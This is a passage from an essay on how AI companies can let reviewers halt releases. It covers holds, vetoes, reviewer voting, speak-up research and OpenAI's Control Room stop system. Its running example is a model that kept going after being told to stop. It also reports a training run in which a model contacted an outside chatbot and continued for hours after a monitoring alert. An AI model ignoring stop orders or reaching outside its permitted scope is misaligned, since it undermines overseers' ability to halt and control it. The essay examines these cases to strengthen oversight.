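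A more practical remedy is to share the evidence before asking for opinions. If all eight reviewers received every test log on the Friday before the meeting, any of them could have noticed the three runs and written the anonymous report. The tester could also keep her report general, for example by asking someone to check how the model responds when told to stop. The launch manager might still suspect her, but he would have less reason to be certain.

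## Authority to stop a release

The launch manager or the chief executive can read an anonymous report and launch anyway. Stop authority would let the tester halt the launch without persuading either of them. In the threshold formula, it raises p, the chance that her objection changes the decision, to nearly 1. The exact value depends on how many colleagues must agree with her, who can lift the halt, and how easily.

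### Five ways to halt a launch

A *veto* lets one person stop a release for as long as she objects, so a single mistaken reviewer could block a sound model indefinitely. Few companies would give that power to each of eight reviewers.

An *expiring hold* stops the release for a set time, such as 48 hours, and then lapses unless a second person or body confirms it. Because an unconfirmed hold delays the release by only two days, the company can give this power to everyone at the checkpoint. But if the board member who should confirm the hold is travelling, the launch team can wait for it to lapse, and nobody has to take responsibility for overriding the objection. The rules should require a written decision to confirm or reject the hold before it lapses.

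Other holds last until someone lifts them. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The company announced what it was waiting for, but not who could lift the hold.

A *two-reviewer hold* needs two signatures. This reduces false alarms and gives the tester someone to share the blame with, but she first has to find a colleague who agrees. A committee can also have the power to delay a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does. A committee can withstand pressure from a chief executive better than one employee can, but it may take days to convene.

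An *automatic stop* takes effect when a measurement passes a limit. Software companies use one to keep their services reliable. Suppose a company wants its website to work 99.9% of the time. Over four weeks, the other 0.1% comes to about 40 minutes of failure, which engineers call the *error budget*. Developers can release new features until failures use up the budget. Releases then stop until the service is reliable enough again. An example policy that Google engineers published in 2018 exempted urgent fixes and security patches, and sent disputes over the calculation to the chief technology officer.

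An AI company could set a 1% limit on runs in which a model continues after being told to stop. The tester found three such runs in 40, or 7.5%. If the true rate were 1%, she would see three or more less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Her test software might still be at fault, but the launch team would have to show that before Thursday instead of assuming it.

Like the fixed triggers in an escalation path, an automatic stop misses problems that nobody measures. Managers may also be tempted to raise the limit after seeing the result. Raising it then amounts to an override and needs to be recorded as one.

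The table sets out workable rules for each form.

| Form | Who can lift it | Must an override be signed and explained? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Only the reviewer who imposed it | No override exists |
| Expiring hold | It lapses, or the confirming person or body ends it early | Yes, by whoever declines to confirm it |
| Two-reviewer hold | The two reviewers, or a named senior executive | Yes, by the executive |
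| Committee's power to delay | The committee, by vote, or the full board | Yes, if the board overrules the committee |
| Automatic stop | Whoever certifies that the measurement is within the limit | Yes, including for any change to the limit |

A signature makes the person in charge answerable for an override, just as a sign-off makes a reviewer answerable for an approval. But signing can become routine. Before the Challenger accident, Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch restriction on the booster seals for six flights in a row. The person in charge should therefore answer the reviewer's stated reason in each override, which should apply to only one release and go to the board with the original objection. If the same restriction is overridden repeatedly, the board can ask whether anyone still takes it seriously.

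### How many objections should it take?

Suppose each of the eight reviewers wrongly objects to a sound release 5% of the time and catches an unsafe one 30% of the time, and that they judge independently. If one objection is enough for a hold, a sound release goes ahead only if all eight approve it. The chance of a needless hold is therefore

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

An unsafe release passes only if all eight miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. If a hold needs two objections, the release also passes when exactly one person objects. For an unsafe release, the probability of passing is then

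0.7⁸ + 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.26.

| Objections needed | Sound releases held | Unsafe releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 6% |
| Two | 6% | 26% |
| Three | 1% | 55% |

Whether one objection or two should be required to hold a release depends on how common unsafe releases are and how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed releases are unsafe. Requiring two objections instead of one avoids about 25 needless holds but lets about two more unsafe releases through. One objection is therefore the better rule if an unsafe release does more than about 13 times as much damage as a needless hold. A serious cyberattack probably does far more than 13 times the damage of a two-day delay, but it might not do 13 times the damage of a three-month delay. A company could therefore let one reviewer impose a short hold and require more people to extend it.

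Real reviewers are seldom independent. Suppose that in half of all reviews the eight reviewers rely on the same summary and form a single shared opinion, while in the other half they judge separately. Each opinion, shared or separate, still has a 5% chance of being an objection if the release is sound and a 30% chance if it is unsafe. If one objection is enough to stop a release, the company would hold 19% of sound releases and pass 38% of unsafe ones. If two are needed, it would hold 5% of sound releases and pass 48% of unsafe ones. In this example, shared opinions reduce false alarms under the one-objection rule, but they also remove half of the extra protection that eight independent reviewers give over a single one.

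A rule that requires two objections to stop a release can let through a flaw that only one specialist has seen. Suppose a flaw shows up only in the tester's runs. She objects 90% of the time, and the other seven reviewers, who have not seen the runs, each object 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. The unsafe model passes 7% of the time if one objection is enough to stop it, but 72% of the time if two are needed. If she can first show the runs to a colleague, who then backs her 70% of the time, the 72% falls to 29%. A two-reviewer hold therefore makes sense only if the second reviewer can look at the evidence before deciding, and even then the company loses a good deal of protection against flaws that one specialist is best placed to find.

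### Approving against one's own evidence

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers object whenever their own evidence worries them. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why jurors might not vote according to their own evidence, even if they all want the right verdict and fear no consequences.

In the model, each juror has a private piece of evidence that points towards guilt or innocence and is right more often than wrong. The jurors vote without talking to each other, and a conviction needs every vote. One juror's vote therefore matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror whose evidence points to innocence may still vote to convict, reasoning that if her vote matters, everybody else must have seen signs of guilt.

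The same reasoning applies to a release that needs approval from all eight reviewers. Approving the release corresponds to voting to convict, and an unsafe model corresponds to an innocent defendant. Suppose again that one model in ten is unsafe, and that 30% of reviewers see a worrying result if the model is unsafe, compared with 5% if it is safe.

1. Before testing, the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 9. Her worrying result is six times as likely for an unsafe model, so the odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.
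2. Her objection makes a difference only if the other seven approve. If any of them objects, the release stops anyway.
3. If all seven approve because they found nothing wrong, that is strong evidence of safety. Seven clean reviews are only (0.7 ÷ 0.95)⁷ ≈ 0.12 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a sound one. The probability that the model is unsafe falls from 40% to about 7%.

Suppose all eight agree that the company should stop a release when the probability of serious harm is above 10%. She would object based on her own evidence alone, but approve after this calculation.

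But the other reviewers can reason the same way, so their approvals no longer prove that they found nothing. In the equilibrium of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, only some of the jurors with contrary evidence vote according to it. With the numbers above, a reviewer who has a worrying result objects about 86% of the time, and 9% of unsafe models pass instead of 6%. With 20 reviewers, each objects only about 35% of the time, and 11% of unsafe models pass. If all 20 acted on their own evidence, fewer than one unsafe model in a thousand would pass.

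Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under a unanimity rule, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. They also found that the rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common.

The jury model partly fits a release panel, since reviewers have private evidence, mostly share an aim, and may know that one objection is enough. Voting at the same time would not solve the problem, because the jurors in the model already do so. But reviewers can normally talk before they vote, and the tester can show her colleagues the test logs. Their evidence also differs in kind, so she has little reason to treat a clean result on biological weapons as evidence about cyberattacks. Probably few people make the jurors' calculation consciously, but a reviewer who thinks "the others would have said something" is making a rough version of it.

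*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added discussion and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Coughlan found that with either addition, jurors would vote on their own evidence under fairly broad conditions, and unanimity then performed well. A short hold is more like a mistrial than an acquittal, because the release is reviewed again instead of being refused for good. This is another reason to prefer holds to vetoes.

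Discussion may help less than Coughlan's result suggests. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen said that requiring unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. He and David Austen-Smith later showed that jurors who are unsure of one another's biases may have reason to distort what they tell each other, and that requiring unanimity can make this worse.

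Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory of strategic voting in a laboratory in 2000 with groups of three and six. When a decision equivalent to conviction required a unanimous vote, many participants voted for it even though their own information pointed the other way, much as the theory predicts. But the larger groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which the theory does not predict. Strategic voting therefore seems real, but it is a weak argument against letting one reviewer hold a release.

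A company can reduce the problem by changing the question on the form from "Should we release?" to "Did your own tests show anything you can't explain?" The first question gives a tester a reason to consider what everyone else must have found. She can answer yes to the second without guessing what her colleagues know. The company can decide beforehand that any yes starts a short hold.

### The same cord at Toyota and Ford

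Factories gave workers the power to stop production long before AI companies did. In Toyota's plants, a worker who notices a fault pulls an *andon* cord above the assembly line. In *The triumph of lean production*, Schifferes (2007) describes watching a worker at the plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pull the cord because a seatbelt fitting was wrong. Five colleagues gathered round and soon fixed the fitting. Schifferes reported that workers at Georgetown pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week.

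He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. His article did not give a source for the counts, and it did not say how many people worked at each plant or how many pulls stopped the line. One comparison between two plants can't establish the cause. But a difference of a thousand to one is too large for plant size to explain, and it is hard to believe that Ford's workers had only two problems a week worth mentioning.

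Besides installing a cord, Ford worked with former Toyota Georgetown staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and created team leaders, according to Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). The device was not new to Ford. *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford’s River Rouge Plant in 1931* (2013), on Michel Baudin's blog, cites a book that describes stop ropes and a signal board at Ford's River Rouge complex, also in Dearborn, in 1931. An operator there recorded where each stop occurred and how long it lasted.

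When a Toyota worker pulls the cord, a team leader comes and tries to solve the problem while the car keeps moving, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). The line stops only if the leader hasn't solved it by the time the car reaches a fixed position. A mistaken pull therefore usually takes just a few moments of one person's time.

A release review could copy this arrangement. On Monday, the tester would call the duty reviewer about her three runs, and preparations for the launch would continue. If nobody had explained the runs by noon on Wednesday, the launch would stop without further action from her. She would be asking for help, which is easier than halting a launch, but the company would still have to deal with the problem before Thursday. Her problem needs a week of work, though, so calls for help would stop launches much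 more often than they stop the line in a car plant.

A high or low rate of pulls may also sustain itself. When workers pull the cord 2,000 times a week, no single pull is remarkable and a worker learns many times a month how team leaders respond, whereas everyone may remember who pulled the cord if it happens only twice a week.

### Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico caused explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had policies that allowed workers to stop any job they thought unsafe. The investigation by the US Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator concluded that the crew had encountered several hazards and warnings that day, and that their failure to stop work contributed to the blowout.

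The most important warning came from a test of whether cement had sealed the well. After the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe, it should have stayed at zero, but it climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Some of the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", an explanation experts later rejected. They repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow, and accepted the result. Wyman Wheeler, a Transocean supervisor, was convinced that something was wrong, according to a colleague's account in the presidential commission's report. His shift ended before the others settled the question.

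A survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier had found safety management relatively strong in many respects, but 46% of respondents thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. That figure does not show how many respondents were afraid themselves, and no one can tell whether fear affected what people did on 20 April.

Much of the Deepwater Horizon crew seems to have believed that the well was safe, so they would have seen no reason to use their authority to stop work. The presidential commission found that neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the negative-pressure test. A standard agreed beforehand could have prevented the argument about the bladder effect, just as a minimum launch temperature could have prevented the argument before Challenger's launch. The tester's three runs raise the same problem, because a tired launch team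 can always find a harmless explanation for an odd result.

### Why people don't use the authority they have

Some of the best figures on unused authority come from airline pilots, because flight data show how often they should have abandoned a landing. If an aircraft is too high, too fast or badly lined up as it nears the runway, airline rules require the pilots to abandon the landing and try again. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for doing so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, found that pilots abandoned only about 3% of the landings where the rules required it.

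Nearly all the other landings ended safely, so the rule looks overcautious to the people who ignore it. In the foundation's research, pilots who had carried on tended to report perceiving less danger and discussing the situation less with their colleagues. Release reviewers could learn the same habit of carrying on, because most models with an unexplained test result will probably do no serious harm either.

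Studies of industrial workers describe other obstacles. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues described permission as one of several influences on decisions to stop work, along with pressure to finish the job and the support workers expected from managers. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae argued in 2021 that workers seldom make a separate decision to stop, and that those who notice a hazard usually change how they do the job and carry on.

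The launch team might add a filter that catches the three odd runs, and the tester might then decide not to impose a hold. That can be sensible, but it can also hide a serious problem, because if nobody understands why the model carried on, nobody knows whether the filter will catch the next case.

These findings make it useful to separate formal authority from *expected backing*, the chance a person gives to leaders supporting her after she stops something. A policy establishes the authority, but she judges the backing from what happened to the last person who used it. Suppose stopping the launch costs the tester 5 if leaders back her and 40 if they don't. If b is the chance that they back her, her expected cost is

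c = 5b + 40(1 − b).

She puts the probability of serious harm at 40%. With p = 1, B = 50 and s = 0, her threshold for stopping the launch is c ÷ 50. If b, the chance of backing, is 90%, c is 8.5 and the threshold is 17%, so she stops the launch. If b is 30%, c is 29.5 and the threshold is 59%, so she doesn't, although her formal authority is the same. She will act only if she thinks the chance of backing is at least 57%.

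How much backing a reviewer expects also depends on how long the hold lasts and who must decide whether to extend it. If a reviewer can impose a 48-hour hold alone and a board member must then decide whether to continue it, the reviewer risks being blamed for two days of delay. If the launch then slips by a month, the board member made that decision. This should reduce both downsides in the example, provided the company doesn't blame the tester for the whole month.

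### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI introduced its Control Room system in November 2026 to stop research jobs, which include training, testing and data processing. The system has no role in deciding whether to release a model. Each job has an identification number, and before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the request fails and the job gets no more output from the model, though the job's own code may keep running.

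OpenAI says the stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. Raj explains that the delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room itself fails, the software denies every request, so a broken safety system halts the work. Under a silence procedure, by contrast, the release goes ahead if a reviewer never opens the email.

The September incident that led OpenAI to halt training shows why a clear order to stop matters as much as a fast mechanism. According to the technology news site CIOL, monitoring software raised an alert about 12 minutes after a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within about three more minutes. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as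 saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, and that this caused confusion over whether it should have been stopped.

If this alert was in the highest-priority category, the run continued about two hours past the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had announced in August. The reviewer had seen the alert, but people may have assumed that if a run continued after an alert, the system had cleared it.

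Control Room can now carry out a stop quickly, but a person or a monitor still has to order it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used the system or how many stops followed false alerts. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether researchers use the system as readily as Toyota's workers pull the cord.

A company could build its release system on the same principle. The servers that offer a model to the public would run it only with a current approval, and a reviewer's hold would suspend that approval. Such a system could have prevented the unapproved test of Bing in India in 2022 if Microsoft had connected its own servers to it.

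## How leaders' reactions and training affect speaking up

A tester can stop a launch within seconds by calling a hold, but has to be willing to do so. Before Challenger's launch, NASA's George Hardy gave Thiokol something close to a veto but also told the company that its advice appalled him. A calmer reply would have made the veto easier to use, though nobody can know whether it would have changed the outcome.

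A leader's reaction can change two quantities in the threshold formula at once, even when the company's rules stay the same. Suppose the chair of Monday's meeting listens carefully to the first person who raises a doubt. The tester lowers her estimate of how much objecting will hurt her (c) from 5 to 3, and raises her estimate of the chance that it changes the decision (p) from 0.2 to 0.3. Her threshold falls from 50% to 3 ÷ (0.3 × 50) = 20%. If the chair sighs and looks at the clock instead, c might rise to 6 and p fall to 0.1. The threshold is then 120%, so nobody objects.

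### An encouraging surgeon and a discouraging one

*Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of a leader's manner on 55 medical students. The students first practised on a surgical simulator, where they burned tissue and then cut it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 randomly assigned students with remarks such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard remarks such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time."

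Later in the operation, the surgeon told every student to cut without burning first. Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 points would be a large effect for a few sentences to have.

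The trial had no neutral surgeon, so it can't show how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. Telling students to save their questions is close to forbidding them to speak, and most chairs are probably less blunt. The students had also just learned the correct order, so the error was plain to them, but the tester doesn't know whether her three odd runs mean anything. No patient was at risk, and the students' part was over within the day, while a launch manager can affect the tester's career for years. Because the surgeon's instruction was wrong every time, the trial also can't show whether encouraged students would have challenged correct instructions, the equivalent of false alarms.

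A similar experiment found a smaller effect. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, put trainee anaesthesiologists in a simulated breathing emergency with a senior colleague who made clearly wrong decisions. The colleague followed a script that made them either strict or open to discussion. The 34 trainees had four chances to object, and the researchers scored how effectively they did so. The median score was 3.5 with the open colleague and 3.0 with the strict one, which was just short of a statistically significant difference. Trainees in both groups generally challenged the colleague poorly.

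Junior staff may defer to an authority even when they know the relevant facts. MDDUS's *Axing the totem pole* describes a simulation in which more than half of the trainee anaesthesiologists gave blood to a Jehovah's Witness when a consultant told them to, although they knew the patient did not want it. Rudeness can also harm performance. Cheney reports in *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* that trainees performed worse in a simulated haemorrhage when an actor played an impatient surgeon.

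### Does training help?

Training reviewers to object more firmly, without changing how leaders behave, may not make them speak up more. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up with 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five institutions in Boston. A randomly chosen 35 took the workshop before a simulated case, and the other 36 took it afterwards. The case gave participants three occasions to object, one each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three. Only a quarter of all participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist.

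In the discussions afterwards, two of the five obstacles that participants mentioned most were uncertainty about the issue and respect for the other person's experience. They also said that a second opinion helped, which is another reason to let the tester show her runs to a colleague before the meeting.

Other trials of training have had better results. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainees who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those with only general teamwork training. Across nine studies with 804 nurses and nursing students, training in assertive communication produced a moderate improvement in speaking up compared with control groups (0.58 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.03). Nurses in the pooled studies spoke up about 38% of the time before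 training and about 78% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence, because people who have just taken a course on speaking up can often guess what the next exercise is testing.

The training may need to last longer than an afternoon. *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed respiratory therapy students at two Canadian schools. All were taught in class to use a script called CUS, in which the speaker says "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue". A random half also practised on a computer simulation. The students then met an anaesthesiologist who kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient got worse, and who ignored their first objections. Students succeeded if they made three clear challenges. With the extra practice, 18 of 23 succeeded, compared with 19 of 27 without it, so the practice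 made no clear difference.

The difference between the schools was much larger. At one, 19 of 20 students (95%) succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 (60%) at the other. The researchers later learned that an instructor at the first school had urged students to challenge authority from the start of their course. They found nobody similar at the second. This evidence is anecdotal, since the researchers did not assign students to schools and the schools may differ in other ways. But it fits the surgeon experiment, where a senior person also made clear that objections were welcome.

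Months later, 34 of the students faced a different problem, in which a doctor broke sterility rules three times, more obviously each time. Only 19 successfully challenged him, and only three used any part of the CUS script. In the recordings, some students looked straight at the doctor as he took equipment out of a rubbish bin, yet could not remember it afterwards. They were busy with a ventilator and had not noticed the problem, so neither assertiveness training nor a kinder doctor would have helped them.

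### Confidence is easier to change than behaviour

Many evaluations of speak-up training measure whether participants feel more able to speak up rather than whether they do. *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* (2022) covers 21 studies, all of which tested what nurses had learned. Only two measured the effect on nurses' behaviour, and none measured patient outcomes.

Self-reports and observed behaviour can give different results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covers 14 attempts to improve speaking up in healthcare, which had mixed results. In one, junior doctors watched videos of senior doctors recalling times when they had found it hard to be assertive. The junior doctors' attitudes towards speaking up to seniors improved, but their behaviour in exercises with simulated patients did not.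 In another, nurses watched senior staff say that they expected and supported speaking up, then discussed the barriers and made plans. The nurses improved on a survey and in their own lists of what they had done, while a control group did not. This suggests that visible support from leaders may help, but no observer checked the nurses' accounts.

Stated confidence may also be too high before training to be a useful measure. *Capability to identify and manage critical conditions* reports a hospital survey in which 98.1% of staff who had taken a course on critically ill patients said they were confident about speaking up, as did 92.4% of staff who had not. If an AI company asked its reviewers whether they would object to a dangerous release, all of them would probably say yes, including any who had stayed silent about one.

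### How pilots learned to challenge captains

Aviation has the longest experience of training both leaders to invite input and their teams to speak up. In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. His crew mentioned the falling fuel level, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US accident investigators urged airlines to teach captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be more assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started a training programme in 1981. The approach became known as *crew resource management* (CRM).

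Besides objecting, CRM teaches crews to share out work, keep track of the aircraft's state and say aloud what they intend to do. Captains learn to ask for information and to treat a challenge as part of the job. Junior pilots learn graded scripts, so they can begin politely and have a next step ready if the captain ignores them. One such script, PACE, has four steps, which the last column adapts to the tester's case.

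| Step | In the cockpit | At the release checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Have you seen our speed?" | "Has anyone looked at the three runs where it carried on?" |
| Alert | "We're too fast to stop on this runway." | "If that's the model and not my software, users can't reliably stop it." |
| Challenge | "We should abandon this landing now." | "We should delay until we know the cause." |
| Emergency | The junior pilot takes the controls. | The tester imposes a hold. |

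Under the simpler *two-challenge rule*, the other pilot takes control if the captain fails to respond to two clear challenges. Medicine has borrowed both ideas. *Patient Safety*, from the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists (WFSA), describes a doctor who thinks a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong side. The surgeon replies that he and a nurse have already checked. The doctor then repeats the concern to the whole team and shows the scans to a senior trainee, who joins in. Healthcare Improvement Scotland recommends structured prompts such as CUS or PACE.

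A script makes objecting easier because everybody knows its steps. When the tester moves from "alert" to "challenge", the launch manager can recognise a standard procedure rather than a colleague losing her temper, but only if he has taken the same training. The tester also needs the authority to impose a hold as the last step, since otherwise she can do nothing more after her second challenge.

US accident investigators studied 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, crew members failed to adequately monitor or challenge each other's errors. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of the 37 accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying roughly equally. This may be because first officers find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers, but captains may also take the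 controls more often in difficult conditions.

Evaluations of CRM generally find that crews like the training and behave differently afterwards in simulators and on observed flights. In 2008, O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 of these evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but they had too little evidence to judge the effect on accidents. Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1980, and CRM may well have prevented some, but the fall in the accident rate is not enough to tell how many. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, training simulators improved and aircraft gained automatic warnings of high ground. Nearly every airline also adopted CRM, so there is no good comparison group.

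AI companies would also have to adapt this training, because pilots can both see the instruments and find out within minutes whether a challenge was right. The tester's colleagues have not seen her runs, and finding out whether she is right will take a week.

### What surveys say about psychological safety

*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that its members can take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake or raising a concern, without being punished or humiliated. Amy Edmondson proposed it as a property of teams in 1999. In 2017, Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples of workers and found that teams that had good relations with their leaders tended to feel safer, and that people who felt safer shared more information and learned more from each other.

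In a 2021 meta-analysis and further surveys, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan treated speaking up and staying silent as separate behaviors. A person can do both, for example by offering many suggestions while hiding one serious worry. They found that psychological safety was more closely related to staying silent less often, while the belief that one can influence decisions was more closely related to speaking up. This is another reason to think that fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile need different remedies.

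Leaders' openness seems to matter too. In a 2007 study, Detert and Burris surveyed employees and managers of a restaurant chain and found that employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas. Psychological safety explained much of the connection.

None of this shows that raising psychological safety would make people speak up more often. People may feel safer because they have already spoken up and come to no harm. A competent manager may produce both a relaxed team and good discussions. When the same employee answers all the questions, a good mood can also make every answer more positive. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* documents that some questionnaires ask what people would do in an imaginary case, such as a friend giving a patient the wrong drug, rather than what they have done.

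The share of people who speak up also depends on how many of them have a concern. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* reports that 68% of healthcare students surveyed across Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries had spoken up to prevent a harmful error, compared with 44% of medical students in an earlier Austrian survey. The researchers suggest that the Austrian students may simply have had fewer concerns.

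Experiments that changed psychological safety would give stronger evidence, but few exist. *Healthcare Professionals Experience of Psychological Safety, Voice, and Silence* notes that there are no proven ways to raise it among healthcare staff. THIS Institute, a healthcare research institute at the University of Cambridge, adds that psychological safety belongs mainly to teams, so it doesn't help people who work in a bad team. A release panel may have a further problem because two of its eight members are outsiders who have had little time to learn how the chair reacts.

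### Four duties for the chair

Advice to leaders is often about attitudes. *Breaking the silence*, for example, lists being approachable, asking for input, admitting one's own limits and not getting defensive. These are sensible, but nurse managers interviewed for *The ideal-reality gap* thought that verbal encouragement alone was not enough. A company can also check more easily whether a chair has carried out a specific duty than whether the chair was approachable, and four duties seem worth requiring.

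The chair should speak last. Laboratory experiments support this, though not in release reviews. Flowers (1977) and Leana (1985) found that groups considered more possible solutions when their leaders held back than when their leaders pushed their own solution from the start. The leaders also differed in how warmly they invited discussion, so the effect of timing alone is uncertain. In simulated emergencies that O’Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed, teams felt less safe when the person leading the discussion afterwards judged their performance negatively. On Monday, the chair should therefore not call the launch "on track" before the reviewers have spoken.

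The chair should also ask each reviewer for the strongest reason to delay, instead of asking whether anyone has concerns. In an experiment by Minson and colleagues (2018), participants sold a music player with a hidden fault. About nine in ten admitted the fault when the buyer asked what problems the player had, about six in ten when the buyer suggested there were none, and fewer than one in ten when the buyer asked a general question. This is direct evidence that wording affects disclosure, but the sellers knew about the fault and stood to gain money by hiding it from a stranger, so applying the result to reviewers is an inference. Reviewers who have no real doubts will also give weak reasons when asked this way, so the chair should ask how seriously each reviewer takes the reason she gives.

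The case for answering every objection in writing rests mostly on inference. King, Ryan and Van Dyne (2018) found that people whose suggestions a manager had turned down were more willing to speak up again if the manager explained the refusal considerately. The study covered suggestions, not safety objections, and the effect of putting the explanation in writing is untested. But it is harder to be vague in writing. The tester's written answer might be, "We don't know why the model carried on. The team will repeat the test 200 times by Wednesday, and we will postpone the launch if it happens again." She can see at once whether that deals with her concern, just as she could see that "We have noted your comments" does not.

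The chair's last duty would be to tell all eight reviewers, a few weeks after the decision, what happened to each objection, including those that proved mistaken. If the fault lay in the tester's software, she learns something useful about her tests, and her colleagues see that a false alarm did her no harm. No trial appears to have isolated the effect of such reports. The case for them comes from surveys linking speaking up to a sense of influence, and from the Martha's Rule evaluation, which found that hospitals needed to do better at telling callers what had happened.

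A chair can carry out all four duties and still make it obvious that she wants to launch. The company can reduce this problem by choosing a chair whose bonus and reputation do not depend on the launch date. Collecting written answers before the meeting would also help, because reviewers would not yet have seen how she reacts to bad news.

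## Measuring whether concerns are raised before release

A company that has added a form, an escalation path and a neutral chair will want to know whether they work. The easiest figure to collect is the number of objections per year. Suppose it doubles from 10 to 20. The table gives three possible explanations, assuming that reviewers are as likely to record a mistaken concern as a well-founded one.

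| What changed | Well-founded concerns | Mistaken concerns | Share recorded | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| More problems | 30 | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| More willingness to speak | 10 | 10 | 100% | 20 |
| More false alarms | 10 | 30 | 50% | 20 |

The new procedures have brought out hidden concerns only if reviewers became more willing to speak. A steady count of concerns is no easier to interpret than a rising one. The NHS's Freedom to Speak Up guardians handled 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, almost the same as the 18,163 in the same months of 2024. This may mean that staff are still willing to raise concerns, as Patient Safety Learning suggests, but it could also mean that staff became more afraid to speak while problems became more common.

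### Why better-led hospital units had more errors

Amy Edmondson ran into this difficulty in a 1996 study of drug errors, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes. She expected well-led hospital units to have fewer errors. Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by checking patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a survey about their units.

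The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly had *more* errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, and it remained when Edmondson controlled for how ill the patients were.

She concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse in one of the punitive units who said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old" after a mistake. Managers of the more open units talked about their own mistakes.

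Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that also turned up in patients' charts. This gap would be expected if good managers mainly affected reporting, but with only eight units it could be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the better-led units may have made fewer errors than the others or just as many.

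A board that ranked its release panels by number of objections could easily mistake the most candid panel for the one with the worst models. As the chart reviews suggest, a partial remedy is to look for problems without relying on anyone to report them. After each release, an auditor could read the test logs, list every result that needed an explanation, and check how many appear in the official record. The auditor would find the tester's three odd runs in the logs but not in Monday's minutes, and still couldn't tell whether she had kept quiet about them or never noticed them.

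### Estimating the voice rate

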